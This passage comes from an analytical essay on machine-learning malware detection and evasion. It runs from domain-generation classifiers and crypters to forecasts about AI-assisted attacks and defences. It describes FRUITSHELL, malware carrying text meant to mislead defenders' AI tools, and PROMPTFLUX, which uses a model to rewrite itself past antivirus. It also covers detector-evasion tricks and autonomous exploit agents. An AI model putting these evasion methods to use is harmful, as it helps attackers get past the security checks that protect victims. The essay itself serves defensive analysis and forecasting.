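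Criminals have used this trick in two large malware families, as Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) reports. The name and description fields of one sample of TrickBot, which steals banking details, contained sentences from a newspaper story about President Trump's impeachment. Samples of Emotet, which can install TrickBot, contained text about an interview Trump had given days earlier. Vitali Kremez, one of the researchers who found the TrickBot samples, said the text was meant to bypass machine-learning engines that examine files without running them. In *Malware Tries to Trump Security Software With POTUS Impeachment*, he likened the trick to a weakness already known in the engine of Cylance, an antivirus company.

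The text came from crypters, programs that disguise malware before its release. Both families' crypters later switched to coronavirus news, according to TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection*. A crypter can serve many kinds of malware, so in this contest too, a new trick can spread through a shared tool.

This case is weaker evidence than the spam record. Kremez inferred the motive from the files, and crypters had long inserted harmless text in the hope that any security software would recognise it as safe. The switch to coronavirus news need not have been a response to a detector either, since the crypters may have used whatever was in the news. Nobody measured how well the padding worked, and SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* calls its overall effectiveness unknown.

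Even so, the case helps to decide between the two readings. Its attackers were malware authors, like those who left their domain generators alone, so a general lack of skill or interest can't explain that neglect. They had a stronger motive to disguise the file than to change the generators, because a machine never becomes a bot if its antivirus software blocks the file, while a bot whose generated domain is blocked may still have another route to its operator. This fits the warning reading, provided that Kremez was right about the motive.

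### Rising investment on both sides

The features in the table do not cover what happens when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growth in investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their model of software vulnerabilities shows why. A system has $N$ flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently with efforts $A$ and $D$, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

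$$E[S] = \min(N,A) \times \frac{N - \min(N,D)}{N}$$

If there are ten flaws and each side puts in two units of effort, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. That number peaks at 2.5 when each side puts in five units, then falls to 0.9 at nine units and to zero at ten, because the defender has found every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern: a point the defender fully covers is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and the attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through at any point and fails otherwise.

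Conficker meets most of these conditions if the points are the names on its daily list. A blocked name was useless, one free name was enough, and the defenders eventually covered the whole list. But the model's $N$ is fixed, whereas Conficker's author raised it two-hundredfold, and the defenders caught up only because the registries could block names in bulk. The order of moves also matters, because each side in the model makes its whole investment in a single round, but a botnet operator can look up which names are still free before registering one. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that further rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they have not explored this in depth.

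The model fits classifiers less well. Even after retraining on CharBot, the LSTM missed 44.8% of CharBot's names at a strict threshold. At that rate, 112 names out of 250 get through, or 22,400 out of 50,000. This is closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's case of a ship defending against missiles. Every interceptor may miss, and they doubt that a ship could fire enough of them to close every path, so larger numbers on both sides keep favouring the attacker. Name-only classifiers may be in an even weaker position, because a second interceptor gets a new chance to hit the same missile, while training again on CharBot would mostly repeat what the network had already learned.

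In the vulnerability model, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender gains when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. The limiting case is a defender who recovers the malware's generator and seed and can then compute a blocklist of exactly the domain names the attacker has.

The DGA record can't confirm or refute the model's account of rising investment, because most malware authors apparently invested almost nothing in evading classifiers. The model takes both sides' investments as given and leaves out what would make an attacker invest more.

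### What holds in all three contests

In the laboratory, adding a few words to a message defeated naive Bayes spam filters, and changing two letters of a generated domain name defeated the LSTM detector. Spammers later used their trick, while malware authors apparently ignored theirs. Laboratory evasion rates are therefore evidence of what will happen if attackers try, but poor evidence of whether they will. Weakness in the laboratory does not show that little harm will follow or that an attack is imminent.

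Attackers in all three contests changed their methods when defences threatened their income. Spammers tested templates against filters, malware authors disguised files that antivirus software might block, and Conficker's author lengthened the list of domain names when defenders began buying them. The precedent still serves as a warning in this limited sense. The evidence is strongest for spam, where the purpose of the changes is clear from the software, and weakest for malware files, where analysts inferred it. Even among spammers, the response was far from universal.

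The known responses took little effort. Attackers reworded templates, pasted in news stories or increased a number in a program, and none of this required a neural network. More elaborate methods would be harder to recognise, so these examples show only what attackers needed to do, and some may have done more.

Ease of evasion was not enough to make attackers respond, however, since malware authors apparently neglected CharBot, which had fewer constraints than any trick open to a spammer. Judging by these three contests, a forecast of evasion should give more weight to how much attackers lose because of a detector, and whether they can tell, than to how easily researchers have beaten it.

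## What the episode implies for forecasts of AI against AI in cybersecurity

People use "AI against AI" for three contests. An attacker's model may generate content, such as an email or a program, that a defender's model classifies as malicious or harmless. An attacking agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, may try to get through a network while a defending agent tries to stop it. Or both sides may use AI to search the same software for flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to repair them. The DGA record is directly relevant to generated content, partly relevant to agents and hardly relevant to software flaws.

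### How each contest compares with generated domains

The closest parallel to the DGA contest is the detection of AI-generated content, such as phishing emails and malware. Like a classifier that sees only the domain name, the detector judges a single item that the attacker made, and it can't be too strict without raising too many false alarms. The attacker has less freedom than the author of a DGA because the emails must persuade and the programs must run, but a language model can write any number that do. Attackers also learn faster than a botnet operator, since they can test a file against antivirus software before releasing it.

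An attacking agent has some of the advantage that a DGA has over defenders, since it needs only one way in and can try again after a failure. But an intrusion takes many steps on the defender's machines, so the attacker doesn't control everything the defending agent sees. The defending agent's task is therefore more like context-based detection than like judging a domain name. The attacking agent also gets quick feedback, because the network responds to each attempt.

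The contest over software flaws involves no classifier to evade and no threshold to set. As with generated domain names, both sides can arrive at the same list, which for domain names happens when analysts recover a malware's generator and seed. Repairing a flaw on every machine removes it permanently, whereas a retrained classifier still misses some names. Garfinkel and Dafoe built their vulnerability model for the contest over software flaws, and in it rising investment helps the attacker first and the defender later.

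### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of the offence–defence balance (what an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to prevent it) differ partly because success can mean many things. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2025) asks what would happen if AI made everything in cybersecurity much cheaper. Defenders might gain because they currently spend more, or attackers might gain because they could attack more often, though the extra attacks might cause more data thefts and fewer long outages. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, and a longer companion paper, CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists 44 effects.

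The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, also leaves the question open. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*, the report finds strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks, but does not claim that AI has made attacks more numerous or severe, because the cause is hard to prove. TechInformed quotes the report's statement that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported".

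Several forecasts favour attackers, at least for now. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation for US policymakers, argues that AI easily shortens the attacker's work of finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. The defender's work of checking alerts, coordinating teams and repairing interdependent systems is harder to speed up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers limits the number of attacks. If AI can replace their labour, that limit disappears, and organisations with outdated defences suffer most. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, grants that AI has traditionally helped defenders but expects the newest models to help attackers more, partly because the best models cost more and more to run. A defender who has to run such a model over a whole network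 would pay more than an attacker who needs it for one weak point.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls it almost certain that AI will make intrusions more frequent and intense, and that a divide will open between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that don't. It expects AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. It judges fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which on the British government's scale means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%.

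The argument that defenders have the advantage rests largely on their control of the network. Lohn notes that they can throttle suspicious connections and require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. They can also run large models on their own servers, while an attacker inside the network has to keep computation and data transfers small to avoid notice. He adds that AI must do defensive work reliably and that defenders must keep up with newly discovered flaws. Attackers can usually tolerate errors, but a defender's faulty patch can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent.

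NCC Group, a security consultancy, adds that defenders can use the most capable models openly and share data with one another, and that every flaw they fix leaves attackers fewer to find. An article in Lawfare describes an "Automation Gap" that widens as the stakes rise. Large organisations have more data for their defensive models to learn from, so AI should change least where states attack well-funded targets. The National Academies also expect defenders to do better in the long run, once they can continuously monitor, test and repair their systems, because they can see their own infrastructure better than any outsider can.

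These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because attackers could gain in the next few years and against weak organisations, while defenders could gain later and in well-funded ones. The sharpest disagreement is over defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. In May 2025 Lohn called layered defences promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was warning that they break down against large-scale adaptive attacks, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of his opinion article in *The National Interest*.

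### Malware that calls a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, lists five pieces of malware with new AI features.

| Malware | What the AI feature does | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes the commands that collect documents | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine search it for secrets | Used in attacks |
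| FRUITSHELL | Fixed text in the program is meant to mislead AI security tools | Used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | A model rewrites the program to evade antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes scripts that steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

Only FRUITSHELL and PROMPTFLUX use their AI feature to evade detection. PROMPTFLUX is the more elaborate of the two and resembles DeepDGA. One version was designed to have a model rewrite its whole code every hour, but the self-updating function was switched off in the samples, and the program could not yet break into anything. FRUITSHELL, which resembles the simpler CharBot, only carries text addressed to the defender's model, and attackers were already using it. Two programs are a tiny sample, but the simpler technique again reached real attacks first.

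Some attackers have since used a language model to prepare malware before release instead of during the attack, so the finished program needs no connection to a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two malware families, aimed at Ukrainian organisations, that contain large amounts of harmless filler code written by a language model. One of them checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in force. Attackers previously padded malware with news stories for the same purpose, but the new filler looks like ordinary code.

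Malware that calls a model while running depends on a company that may cut off its access. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. The developers of PROMPTSPY, a later program for Android phones, evidently expected to lose access, because its operators can send it new access keys. Calls to a model also add network traffic that a defender can look for, though many innocent programs send the same kind of traffic to the same legitimate services.

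Google can most easily observe misuse of its own models, and PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSPY and HONESTCUE (a downloader described in the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026) all call Google's Gemini. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave much less for Google to find. Google's reports are therefore a biased sample, as a malware archive is, and they probably make live calls to a model look more important than code a model wrote in advance.

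### Agents in undefended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests attacking agents on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks of machines, services and flaws, which experts arrange so that each step of an attack leads to the next. The agent starts at the point of first access and must complete the attack alone. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AISI found that models succeeded 50% of the time on separate, shorter apprentice-level tasks, up from 10% in early 2024.

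The ranges have no defending AI or other active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Success on one therefore shows that an agent can find its way through a network when nobody is trying to stop it.

A simple calculation shows how much that omission matters. Suppose that an intrusion takes 30 steps and each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting the defender. The chance of getting through unnoticed is

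$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

If the defender learns nothing from the attempts that set off alarms, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 91% chance that at least one goes unnoticed, so attacking on a large scale could get past a layered defence. If the first alarm instead leads the defender to tighten the checks, so that each step has a 15% chance of an alert, the chance of getting through falls to 0.8% per attempt. How quickly defenders react may matter more than how capable the agent is, and tests on a range without defenders cannot measure reaction speed.

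Evidence from real attacks has changed quickly. In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that someone had used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Google's analysts had not yet seen a fully autonomous pipeline in real attacks. Ten weeks later, according to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), they reported that attackers had for the first time automated finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

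That finding makes the statement in the *International AI Safety Report*, though accurate when published, a poor guide to the situation at the end of the year. It doesn't refute the NCSC's forecast, because exploiting recently patched websites is only part of an advanced attack.

Attackers have also adopted free AI agent frameworks built to test network security. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors, Markovic reports. Shared tools spread a new method quickly, as spam software and crypters did. Google's analysts say the frameworks trade stealth for speed and leave traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. An agent could presumably be less conspicuous if it worked more slowly, but it would then lose some of the speed that makes it worth using. Noisy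 behaviour is therefore harder to disguise than the spelling of a domain name, at least until better models can work both quickly and quietly.

### Repairs that reveal the flaw

The automated system that Google's analysts found on an exposed server compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch to work out which flaw had been repaired. It then wrote an exploit and ran it against sites that might not have installed the patch yet. A botnet operator whose generated domain is blocked learns only that the name is lost, but a published patch also reveals a flaw that attackers can use against everyone who hasn't installed it. Models are especially good at turning patches into exploits, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, because the attacker has only a limited set of code versions, release notes and research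 to search.

Human researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit, according to a 2017 study that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites. Suppose an organisation installs patches 30 days after their release.

| Time to write an exploit | Time to install the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 30 days | 9 |
| 1 day | 30 days | 29 |
| 1 day | 10 days | 9 |

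Only faster installation changes these numbers. They are measured from the patch's release, so writing the patch sooner with AI does not affect them. Lohn notes that administrators already struggle to install updates promptly because many updates require a restart and some downtime, and he recommends funding ways to patch systems while they run.

Attackers and defenders compete more evenly over zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has patched. In controlled tests AI agents can find 77% of software vulnerabilities, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Calculating that percentage requires knowing how many flaws there are, so it is little evidence of how many an agent would find in software that nobody has fully examined. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them.

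In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Its warning to the software's maker may have prevented a mass attack. Google bases its belief that AI was used on the style of the code, including an apparently hallucinated severity rating.

NTN24 reports that attackers used an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. One month doesn't establish a trend, and the totals don't show how many of the exploits involved AI. Models also make extra work for defenders. After patches for two flaws came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by models, and security teams had to find out which worked.

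### Cheaper code, same benefit

Coding models reduce $C$, the cost of switching to an evasive method, but don't change the rest of the decision rule. In the $100,000 botnet example, each percentage point of victims behind a blocking classifier is worth $80 to an author who evades it. If a coding model cuts the cost of programming a new generator from $200 to $20, the operator of an existing botnet still has to pay the other $1,800 for testing, sending out the update and registering names from both lists.

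| Who switches | Cost of switching | Share of victims classifiers must protect before switching pays |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a new family, by hand | $200 | 2.5% |
| Author of a new family, with a coding model | $20 | 0.25% |
| Operator of an existing botnet, by hand | $2,000 | 25% |
| Operator of an existing botnet, with a coding model | $1,820 | 23% |

The drop in programming effort makes a large difference to new malware families but almost none to existing botnets. If classifiers protect nobody, malware authors have no reason to deploy an evasive generator, even one that takes no effort to write. An author might still get one accidentally by asking a model for a DGA and accepting whatever it writes. A rise in CharBot-like generators would then be weak evidence that classifiers had started to hinder malware.

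### When AI detection becomes common

If blocking classifiers protected half of the victims, evasion would be worth $4,000 to the operator in the example, enough to pay for any switch in the table. But defenders would retrain, and the attacker would have to pay again. Coding models could matter most here, by lowering the price of each new version. If defenders undid each evasion within a week, keeping up for a year would take 52 new versions, which would cost $10,400 at $200 each but only $1,040 at $20. The lower price would make it worth continuing a contest that the attacker should otherwise give up. This calculation applies better to emails and malware files, which attackers replace all the time anyway, than to domain generators, because each new version of a generator has to reach machines already infected.

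The number of different detectors also affects the result. If five companies each protect 10% of the victims, getting past one company's detector is worth $800. An attacker who needs $1,000 of work to get past each detector would not attack any of the five, but would spend $1,000 to get past a single detector that protects 50%. Lohn warns that AI may concentrate technology in a few providers, so that the same failure repeats across many systems. But variety helps only if each detector needs its own evasion, and CharBot got past an LSTM and two random forests without being modified for any of them.

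A language model that examines a suspicious program also reads any text inside it, so an attacker can try to give it instructions. Domain classifiers could misjudge a name, but they didn't have this weakness. FRUITSHELL's developer tried to exploit it by including such text in the program, which suggests that some attackers already expected AI tools to examine their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say how well the text worked or how many victims used such tools.

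Attackers under pressure may also switch to methods that the detector doesn't examine. Most of the intrusions that Google's analysts described in November 2026 still began with stolen login details or unpatched systems. A classifier for phishing emails can't catch an attacker who bought a password, just as a domain classifier can't catch a bot that reads its instructions from a social network. Widespread AI detection could therefore reduce the number of malicious emails and files that get through while hardly changing the number of break-ins.

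### What faster retraining leaves slow

Automated retraining would speed up only some of the defender's work. A model can help take malware apart and label the results, but noticing a missed attack and checking for false alarms would still take time.

| Step | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the new method | 30 days | 30 days |
| Obtain and label examples | 5 days | half a day |
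| Retrain | 3 days | half a day |
| Check for false alarms | 3 days | 3 days |
| Distribute | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 42 days | 35 days |

Making two of the steps six to ten times faster shortens the whole cycle by a sixth. Retraining a system on what it has already flagged doesn't help with noticing attacks either, since the ones it misses never enter its training data. An independent signal, such as a burst of failed lookups or a machine that contacts unfamiliar servers at night, could make the first step much shorter. The continuous monitoring that the National Academies describe would supply such signals, but only in organisations that can afford it.

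Checking for false alarms may even get slower. Google's analysts recognised the AI-assisted zero-day exploit by its neat layout and textbook explanations. Ordinary programmers now use the same models, so a detector trained to flag this style would also flag much legitimate software. It would face the same limits as classifiers that see only domain names. The more closely malicious code resembles other code, the less a detector can gain from judging its style, however often it is retrained.

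### How the forecasts fare

The episode supports the NCSC's expectation that attackers will mostly improve what they already do. Malware authors kept arithmetic generators because those were good enough. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports a similar view from Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, that attackers in 2026 mostly exploit known, unpatched flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. Both observations come from attacks that defenders detected, so they are weaker evidence about the most careful attackers.

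The episode also supports forecasts of a widening gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations. An old method stays profitable as long as enough victims lack the defence against it. Random-letter domains remained in use after neural detectors arrived, and old spam filters still caught a fifth of all spam in 2010. Better AI defences at large companies would therefore leave simple attacks in use against everyone else.

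The National Academies expect attackers to gain first because defensive work is hard to speed up, and that reasoning fits the DGA record well. Defenders lost time noticing new generators, obtaining samples and, in Conficker's case, getting over 100 registries to cooperate. A lack of computing power never held them up. The forecast that attackers will gain first is less certain, because Conficker's opponents did catch up and the weakness of domain classifiers apparently made little difference to how much damage botnets did.

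A botnet operator can avoid the failed lookups only by giving something up, which lends some support to Lohn's advice to impose delays and friction. However, most of this evidence comes from tests and calculations, and it doesn't show how well throttling would work against an agent.

The episode weakens NCC Group's forecast that defenders will benefit from access to better models. Defenders had better models than botnet operators in 2019, yet CharBot evaded them by introducing two typos into the names of listed websites. A better model can't extract information that its input doesn't contain. The forecast remains plausible for agents and for finding flaws, where a more capable model does find more, but even there the lead may be short. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though the institute cautions that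 this may not hold for the most recent advances.

CNAS's argument based on the cost of running models also fails for generated domains, because the effective attacks needed hardly any computation. The argument is stronger for agents. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts call the price of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, although some attackers avoid paying by stealing access. NTN24 reports cases in which the victim's bill for a single day exceeded $100,000.

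The DGA record is a reason not to infer numbers of attacks from test scores. For years after tests showed evasion rates above 90%, nobody is known to have used the method. The same caution applies to an agent's success on a cyber range, and it supports the *International AI Safety Report*'s decision not to say that attacks have grown because of AI.

But this history gives no reason to expect that criminals will ignore AI. An adversarial generator such as DeepDGA could only help them evade a detector that few of them seem to have noticed. An agent that finds vulnerable websites brings in more victims even if there is no detector to evade, so attackers have a reason to use it that malware developers never had for adopting DeepDGA. By November 2026, both criminals and suspected state spies were experimenting with such agents.

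Some other forecasts cannot be tested against the history of generated domains. Whether repair will overtake the discovery of flaws depends on how many flaws there are and how fast organisations install patches, and neither has a counterpart in classifying domain names. The prediction in Lawfare that AI will calm cyber conflict between states concerns attackers whose malware seldom reaches the archives. When fully automated advanced attacks will arrive depends on the abilities of models that did not exist when malware authors were choosing their generators.
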